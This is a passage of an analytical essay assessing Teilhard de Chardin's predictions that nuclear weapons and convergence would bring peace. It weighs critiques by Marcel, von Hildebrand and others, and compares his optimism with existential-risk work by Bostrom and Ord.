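One argument is that the weapons are too destructive to use, so armed conflict of every kind becomes impossible. The War Department had already suggested that the bomb might end all wars. In September 1946 this argument had an obvious gap, since only the United States had the bomb, and it had about nine. Fear of the bomb could not restrain both sides until the Soviet Union had one too, and it did not test one until 1949.

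Taken literally, the prediction has failed. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program's yearly count, *UCDP* (2026), records 65 armed conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since its data began in 1946. Eight were between states, also a record, and thirteen were wars, meaning that each killed at least 1,000 people in battle within the year. Organised violence of all kinds killed about 244,600 people. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict trends*, counts 35 countries with a conflict on their territory. There are far more states now than in 1946, so more conflicts are possible, and the death toll is far below that of the Second World War. Even so, the programme names four pairs of states that fought in 2025 (Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, India and Pakistan, Israel and Syria), and each pair includes at least one nuclear power.

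The narrower claim that nuclear powers would avoid all-out war with each other has held up better. No two of them have fought such a war, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. Fear of the bomb is one explanation, but the political scientist John Mueller argued in 1988 that the memory of the Second World War and general contentment with its result would have kept the superpowers at peace even without nuclear weapons. Fear of nuclear war also doesn't prevent smaller wars. In 1965 Glenn Snyder described what people now call the stability–instability paradox, in which two sides who both know that nuclear war would be suicidal feel freer to fight smaller wars.

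There were also close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis, on 27 October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. By several accounts its captain wanted to fire, and Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, talked him out of it. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles on their way, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm. More recently, as SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) describes, India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases in May 2025 that probably had nuclear roles, though both governments took steps to avoid escalation. (SIPRI is the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.)

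The 81 years without nuclear use are consistent with Teilhard's view that nuclear war is impossible, but they would also be unsurprising if the risk were substantial. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk has been a steady 1% a year. The chance of getting through 81 years without nuclear use would then be 0.99^81, or about 44%. At the same rate, the chance of at least one use in the next hundred years would be about 63%.

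His other reason, which he thought more important, is that war will die "at its source in our hearts". He argues that science has opened so vast a field for conquest that military victories will soon look trivial, and that people who work together toward one goal will begin to love each other. In July 1946, the United States had exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll, after the US Navy moved 167 islanders off the atoll for the tests. He sees even these tests as heralds of a humanity at peace.

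If shared research were making conquest trivial, states would be losing interest in their arsenals. They cut them heavily after the Cold War, but those reductions are coming to an end. SIPRI puts the world total at 12,187 warheads in January 2026, with more than 2,100 on high alert. About 9,745 are in stockpiles for potential use, roughly 130 more than a year earlier, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026). New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. In May, the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. The three largest nuclear powers do plan to talk, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports in December. The association's editorial that month raises a reasonable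 question in its title, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

The Manhattan Project is also an odd model for peace. Teilhard admires it as the largest union of minds ever achieved, and he grants that a world crisis forced people into it. But they united in secret, against an enemy, to build a weapon. Scientists from hostile countries can work together without bringing peace. Americans and Russians kept running the International Space Station together after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but the war continued.

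William James had a similar idea in *The Moral Equivalent of War* (1910). He wanted to conscript young people into an army against nature, to work in mines, on fishing fleets and on roads, so that they could exercise the soldier's virtues without killing anyone. James assumed that a government would have to set this up and that people would need training for it, whereas Teilhard relied on the attraction of research.

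### Peace and large numbers

Four months later, in *Faith in Peace*, Teilhard made the case more generally. He was writing while the victorious powers argued over the peace treaties, and he thought that people who predicted another war were helping to bring it on. Such predictions can lead to war when each side arms because it expects the other to attack. But fear can also make people careful, as it did when the Cuban missile crisis frightened Washington and Moscow into setting up their hotline in 1963.

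Teilhard lists the usual reasons for expecting war: there have always been wars, people are wicked, and life is a struggle for existence. He answers all of them by arguing that human lineages converge. Animals destroy each other, he says, because their lineages diverge and each survives by supplanting the rest. Human lineages survive by uniting, so he concludes that everything that once made for war "now makes for peace".

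The conflict figures are evidence against this. Of the 65 conflicts in 2025, 57 were not between states. Most of those set a government against people in its own country, who commonly share roads, markets and relatives with their opponents. Teilhard's own writing raises another difficulty. TIME's *The Noosphere Revisited*, an admiring review of his essays, quotes a 1945 passage in which he says that each new war only binds the nations into a tighter knot. If war also draws humanity together, humanity can keep converging without ever giving up war.

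He then declares that peace is certain and "only a matter of time", because human freedom may fail in detail but cannot err "statistically". Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,001 people choose for or against union, each with a 0.6 probability of choosing it. If they choose independently, the chance that union fails to win a majority is less than one in ten billion. If they all copy one person, that chance is 40%. If they form seven nations of 143 people, and each nation votes as a block with the same 0.6 probability, union wins about 71% of the time. The reliability of the result therefore depends on the number of separate decisions, which convergence reduces.

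The statistical argument also works only if each person is more likely than not to choose union. If each person chose it with a probability of 0.4, large numbers would make its defeat almost certain. Teilhard assumes that the tendency runs towards union, and when he says that freedom cannot err statistically, he adds in a parenthesis "without cosmic contradiction". His certainty therefore comes from his conviction that the universe must succeed, as it did in his argument about comets, and the statistics add very little. A majority is the wrong test in any case. Most people on the submarine in 1962 may have wanted to live, but a few officers could have fired the torpedo.

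Teilhard expected this peace to be a tense common effort in research, a war in "sublimated" form, because he thought a world of effortless ease would bore people to death. He blames the quarrels of 1947 on "immobilism", the resistance of those who do not want to advance, and says that efforts to unite will fail until everyone believes in progress. That condition is hard to reconcile with his claim that peace is certain. He also misjudges the quarrels, since the Soviet and American governments both believed fervently in science and the future but disagreed about whose future it would be.

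### The failures in detail

In *Pierre Teilhard De Chardin* (1966), the Reformed theologian Cornelius Van Til opened his critique with long quotations from the bomb essay, including its reference to Arizona. He found its optimism striking and remarked that, by Teilhard's account, anyone who was afraid that morning had missed the meaning of the event. This reading is fair. Teilhard does say that people must now think twice before doing something that might destroy the earth, but he offers this as proof of how great their new power is and doesn't return to it.

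Jürgen Moltmann, a German Protestant theologian, made a graver charge in *Jesus Christ for Today's World* (1994). According to Cornwall's summary in *The Redemption of Evolution* (2007), Moltmann says that Teilhard celebrated even the bomb dropped on Hiroshima as evidence of scientific progress and forgot that evolution has victims. Moltmann holds that Christ redeems those whom selection leaves behind, so that redemption works backwards from the future into the past, and he refuses to see Christ as the force that drives evolution. The charge needs a small correction, because in the essay Teilhard celebrates the bomb's test, not its use on Hiroshima. But he does leave out the victims, and this matters for "Faith in Peace" as well. When Teilhard says that freedom may fail in detail, he is considering only the total and leaving out the people for whom it fails, who by 1947 included the dead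 of two cities.

Teilhard's admirers answered the general complaint that he underrated evil. Christianity Today's *Review of Current Religious Thought* (1962) reports the French Jesuit Henri de Lubac's view that Teilhard's optimism rested on faith, not on nature. This fits the end of the bomb essay, where everything depends on God, but not the prediction of peace, for which Teilhard gives two reasons without mentioning God. Nor does it fit "Faith in Peace", where he claims to speak as a "geo-biologist". A Christian who trusts God with the end of history also has no particular reason to expect peace before it, since God could bring history to its end with or without a nuclear war.

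## The charge of naive optimism and the comparison with existential-risk research

Critics call Teilhard de Chardin naive for different reasons. Some say he trusted technology and collective organisation too much, others that he played down evil, and others that he treated progress as guaranteed. These charges need separate answers, since someone can take suffering seriously and still be wrong to think that history must end well.

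### Marcel and the doctors at Dachau

On 21 January 1947 Teilhard debated in Paris with Gabriel Marcel, a Catholic existentialist philosopher, on how far the material organisation of humanity leads it to spiritual maturity. Michael Latzer (2001), in *The Marcel-Teilhard Debate*, compares what they said with what they wrote elsewhere. Teilhard held that anyone who begins to know a thing in its entirety is moving from the material to the spiritual. Marcel called this an anti-Christian idea that led back to Prometheus, who stole fire from the gods. To test it, he asked what the "integrating consciousness" of the doctors at Dachau was worth. Those doctors had killed prisoners in experiments on freezing and low air pressure, and six weeks before the debate an American court at Nuremberg had begun to try 23 people for Nazi medical crimes.

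Teilhard answered that "man, to be man, must have tried everything to the very end". According to Time's *Fresh Look at the Exile Priest*, this astonished the audience. He was not defending the doctors. A blog essay, *When a Jesuit Evolutionist and a Religious Existentialist Cross Paths* (2016), quotes his biographer Claude Cuénot as saying that Teilhard added he had never denied people could be both intelligent and perverse. But his principle gives no reason to stop the doctors, who were also trying something new. In its judgment that August, the Nuremberg court limited what may be tried by setting out ten rules for experiments on human beings, beginning with the subject's voluntary consent.

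Marcel thought the technician's pleasure in mastering inanimate things was innocent and even noble. But he feared, as Latzer explains, that people who live among planned things come to see themselves as things to be planned. Teilhard gives some grounds for this fear. In *The Phenomenon of Man* he calls for "a nobly human form of eugenics" in the coming centuries. He meant something gentler than the Nazi programme, but he does not say who would decide which human traits were worth having. John Slattery (2024) examines this side of his writings in *The Extent and Impact of Racism and Eugenics*.

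Marcel also doubted that joining minds would produce anything good, and suspected that international congresses offered a false unity. The philosopher Dietrich von Hildebrand, who had left Germany because he opposed the Nazis, went further in *Teilhard de Chardin: A False Prophet* (1967). He called the idea of a collective "superconsciousness" totalitarian, and incoherent because consciousness always belongs to someone. He argued that a fusion of minds would destroy love, which requires two separate persons.

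Teilhard's usual answer was that union makes people more distinct. Von Hildebrand quoted this answer but pointed out that two pages later Teilhard celebrates the "totalization" of the individual in collective man. The theologian Donald Gray offers a better defence in *The Phenomenon of Teilhard* (1975). He shows that Teilhard did not expect science and technology to create a human community, because they could make nations depend on one another but could not supply the love that joins people as persons. Teilhard also complained that the whole world spent less on pure research in a year than on one large warship, and that scientists had to serve industry and armaments.

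*The Phenomenon of Man* supports both sides. In it, Teilhard says that the mass movements of his time had produced the ant-hill instead of brotherhood, which is not a naive view. In the same passage he asks whether modern totalitarianism, monstrous as it is, might be "the distortion of something magnificent". He wanted a union of persons, so von Hildebrand is wrong about his aim. But he trusted collective organisation too readily if he could see the totalitarian state as a good idea gone wrong. As Latzer notes, Teilhard put Omega thousands of years away, which leaves a long time for bad attempts at unity.

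### Evil as disunion

According to Cuénot, Teilhard also said in the debate that the concentration camps only showed more intensely what evil always is, a refusal of unity and of the love of God. The Dachau doctors are a poor example of refusing unity, because they worked as a team for a state that demanded unity from its people. The blog essay similarly argues that the Nazis had a clear vision of a united future humanity. Teilhard could rightly reply that a unity built on murder is false, but the murder is what makes it false, so one needs to know that killing prisoners is wrong before one can tell good unity from bad.

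Von Hildebrand accuses Teilhard of turning good and evil into higher and lower stages of evolution, and so removing the moral struggle within each person. The historian of religion R. C. Zaehner, whom Gray quotes, wrote that Teilhard had no more sense of the "wickedness of evil" than an average nature mystic, and that his confidence in convergence made a mockery of suffering. Gray asks how Teilhard could finish *The Phenomenon of Man* without discussing evil seriously, and then add only a brief appendix on it eight years later.

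In the appendix, Teilhard distinguishes four kinds of evil: disorder and failure, decomposition, solitude and anxiety, and the pains of growth. All four come with evolution, because most of its many trials fail, living bodies decay, thinking beings feel lost in a dark universe, and progress takes effort. An essay in *Koinonia*, the journal of the Anglican and Eastern Churches Association, objects that none of this has any obvious connection with human sin. Teilhard seems to have sensed this gap. At the end he asks, without answering, whether the amount and malice of evil in the world might be more than evolution can explain without some catastrophe or deviation at the beginning.

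His defenders have a reasonable case. The Jesuit theologian Henri de Lubac conceded that Teilhard had not covered the whole problem of sin but argued, in a passage Gray quotes, that he had recovered an old Christian teaching that sin scatters people and breaks things apart. Gray adds that Teilhard had experienced suffering in the war and had a lifelong anxiety about meaninglessness, which Christopher Mooney had also discussed in *Teilhard de Chardin and the Mystery of Christ* (1966). Gray also suggests that Teilhard feared gloomy predictions would fulfil themselves and hoped cheerful ones would too. This may well explain why he wrote so little about horrors. It is also a reason to discount his forecasts, since a writer who chooses evidence for its effect on morale is unlikely to judge probabilities well.

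The Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain made an objection that sympathy for victims, however great, would not answer. In *Le paysan de la Garonne* (1966), which von Hildebrand quotes, he granted that Teilhard's picture of all creation moving towards God has grandeur. But he asked how it could help a person understand the cross, or grace, whose presence in one soul he valued above all of nature. Teilhard had more to say about this than Maritain allowed. *The Divine Milieu* has many pages on how a believer may meet God in illness, ageing and death. The charge that Teilhard ignored pain and loss therefore fails, though the charge that he had little to say about cruelty is much stronger.

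### Whether he guaranteed success

Von Hildebrand also says that Teilhard implicitly denied free will by treating evolution as something that goes on regardless of what anyone chooses. His evidence is thin, consisting mainly of a sentence from a letter where Teilhard calls humanity's moral and social development a natural consequence of organic evolution. But Teilhard wrote an essay about choosing, *The Grand Option*, and he would have had no reason to fear a strike or a schism if he had denied free will.

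A more careful critic would say that Teilhard left individuals free but treated the outcome as fixed. The *Koinonia* essay makes roughly this criticism, saying that he recognises humanity can annihilate itself yet sees the world as advancing inexorably to a good end. In *The Human Rebound of Evolution* he writes that the pressure of a crowded planet must force people to unite whether they want to or not. In a 1934 passage that von Hildebrand quotes, he said that if he lost his faith in Christ, in God and in spirit, he would still believe in the world and in its infallibility. Even Gray, who is mostly sympathetic to him, finds him too intent on guaranteeing the outcome.

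De Lubac and Mooney stress that Teilhard treated freedom as real and failure as possible. Gray adds that human work only prepares for the end, which God alone brings about. Their reading is accurate for what Teilhard wrote from 1948 onwards, but it doesn't fit the main text of *The Phenomenon of Man* or his 1947 prediction of peace. So the charge of naive optimism is justified for the years when he wrote his best-known book.

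Marcel thought certainty of this kind was dangerous as well as mistaken. In *Man Against Mass Society*, he warns that people who believe history has a direction will permit almost any atrocity against those who seem to stand in its way. Teilhard proposed no atrocities, but he did blame the quarrels of his day on people who resisted progress, which is a mild form of what Marcel feared. In *The Phenomenon of Teilhard de Chardin*, D. Gareth Jones objects as a scientist that he cannot see how anyone could test most of Teilhard's generalisations. The promise of success is a good example, because it has no date and so cannot be disproved as long as people survive.

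### Bostrom's four classes

Researchers on existential risk share Teilhard's sense of what is at stake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for a good future. He sorts these catastrophes by whether and how humanity reaches "technological maturity", the point at which a civilisation has nearly all the productive power and control over nature it could ever have. In *extinction*, humanity dies out before reaching maturity. In *permanent stagnation*, it survives but never reaches maturity. In *flawed realisation*, it reaches maturity in a way that is bad and cannot be put right. In *subsequent ruination*, it reaches maturity with good prospects but later ruins them.

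Teilhard's strike belongs under permanent stagnation, since people would live on for a time but stop inventing and building. It would count as an existential catastrophe only if it lasted, and the strikers' grandchildren might lose interest in the arguments for despair and go back to work. Teilhard gives little reason to think they wouldn't, beyond his belief that people who have once asked whether life is worth the effort cannot forget the question.

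The schism is harder to place, because Teilhard and Bostrom agree that humanity could lose everything but disagree about what that would mean. Teilhard regards the rebels' choice as the worst possible failure, but Bostrom might count it as a success if they were free, happy and secure in the world they had mastered. Conversely, if everyone accepted Omega and left the planet behind, an observer who did not believe in Omega would see a flourishing species come to an end, and would probably call it subsequent ruination.

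Teilhard and Bostrom agree more closely about whether anything could replace humanity. Bostrom thinks it far from certain that another intelligent species would evolve on Earth after humans died out, especially if the great apes died too, and such a species might not care about anything humans value. Teilhard concluded from humanity's irreplaceability that it would survive, while Bostrom and his Oxford colleague Toby Ord conclude that people must protect it.

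Historians of ideas about human extinction help explain the difference. In *X-Risk* (2020), Thomas Moynihan argues that for most of history people could not see extinction as a final loss, because they assumed that the universe was full of minds and that whatever perished would return elsewhere. Émile Torres argues in *Human Extinction* (2023) that Christian beliefs about the soul and God's plan also kept people from considering extinction for centuries. Teilhard gave up the comfort of expecting a return elsewhere when he argued that humanity was irreplaceable, but he kept the Christian assurance that Torres describes and tried to support it from biology.

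### What survivors can learn from having survived

Teilhard draws confidence from the universe's past successes, but only survivors can look back on them. This selection effect limits how far those successes can support his confidence.

Suppose thinking species arose on 2,000 planets. On half the planets, each species had a 90% chance of dying out before now, and on the other half, a 1% chance. About 100 species would survive on the dangerous planets and 990 on the safe ones. All of them would have an unbroken past, so none could tell from that alone which kind of planet it lived on. Survival would still be some evidence of safety, because a survivor picked at random would have a 91% chance of coming from a safe planet. Philosophers dispute how far this reasoning applies to one's own case. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom argued in 2010 that the historical record makes catastrophes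 look rarer than they are, while Teruji Thomas argued in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that there is no such bias.

Teilhard's version is weaker than the example, because he insists that the steps were improbable. If it took ten steps to reach thought, each with a one-in-ten chance, about one planet in ten billion would complete them all. Its inhabitants might feel that the universe was on their side, but if the next step were like the others, they would still have only a one-in-ten chance of completing it. Teilhard would answer that such a long run of luck suggests the process was biased towards success. That would be a fair inference for a spectator who had picked the planet in advance, but not for the inhabitants, who could never have found themselves on a planet that failed.

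Humanity's long survival can still put a limit on the risk from some dangers. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Michael Bonsall (2019) reasoned from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. If natural causes had a 1 in 14,000 chance of ending the species each year, it would have had less than one chance in a million of lasting so long. With an annual risk of 1 in 87,000, its chance of surviving would have been about one in ten. They concluded that the true risk is probably lower still, and that survivorship bias was unlikely to change the result much. So Teilhard was probably right not to worry much about comets, though for the wrong reason. But the three researchers stressed that past survival does not put the same limit on the risk from dangers that earlier humans never faced, such as nuclear and biological weapons.

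### The odds of arriving

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from all natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 per century. If that risk stayed constant, humanity would have about a 37% chance (0.9999^10,000) of lasting a million years. Its chance of lasting eighty million years, the age of the animal groups with which Teilhard compared it, would be less than 1 in 10^34. But people can change the risk. In 2022 NASA altered a small asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it.

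Ord's estimate of the total existential risk over the next hundred years was far higher, at about 1 in 6. He attributed almost all of it to human activity, with the largest share, about 1 in 10, coming from artificial intelligence not aligned with human aims. In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), he judged that the risk from climate change had since fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. These are one person's careful judgements, and he did not mean 1 in 6 as a permanent rate. If the risk stayed at 1 in 6 per century, humanity would have about a 16% chance of avoiding existential catastrophe for ten centuries and about a 1 in 83 million chance of avoiding it for a hundred centuries.

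Humanity is therefore likely to reach any distant goal only if the risk falls. If the risk started at 1 in 6 this century and halved every century after that, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be about 70%. Ord guesses that humanity has roughly an even chance of avoiding all such catastrophes, which makes sense only if he expects the risk to fall steeply after this century. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), doubts that anyone has good grounds to expect such a fall. Ord and Teilhard both hope for a future much safer than the present, but Ord makes his hope depend on what people do about particular dangers, and later generations can check whether they did it.

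### Holding research back

Teilhard's refusal to restrain research, like his remark to Marcel about trying everything, fits his view that life advances by groping, that is, by making many attempts and keeping the few that work. Bostrom stated the basic objection in 2002: "Our approach to existential risks cannot be one of trial-and-error." Groping works for a species with many members or a planet with many species because the survivors carry on after a failure, but an existential catastrophe would leave nobody able to try again.

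Bostrom partly agrees with Teilhard that research cannot be stopped. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he suggests that if science and technology keep advancing, people will eventually acquire every important capability that is possible, but they may be able to choose the order. He had already proposed in 2002 slowing the development of dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Suppose a new weapon would arrive in 2040 and the defence against it in 2050. If people delayed the weapon by ten years, they would still get both inventions, but they would no longer spend a decade without a defence.

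The history of the atomic bomb gives this idea some support. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement suggesting that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists, who had tested impure graphite, turned instead to heavy water, which was scarce, and they never got a reactor to run. In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in *Science* urged their colleagues not to create mirror bacteria. The molecules of these bacteria would be mirror images of those in natural life, and the bacteria might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants. Some of the 38 had hoped to build such cells. But the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

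Restraint can also go too far. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers what would happen if a discovery made it easy for a few people to destroy civilisation. He thinks preventing this might require worldwide government and constant surveillance of everyone, but admits that such powers could produce a lasting tyranny, which might itself be an existential catastrophe. Marcel feared that planners would come to treat people as things to be planned, and he would have disliked this remedy as much as he disliked Teilhard's optimism.
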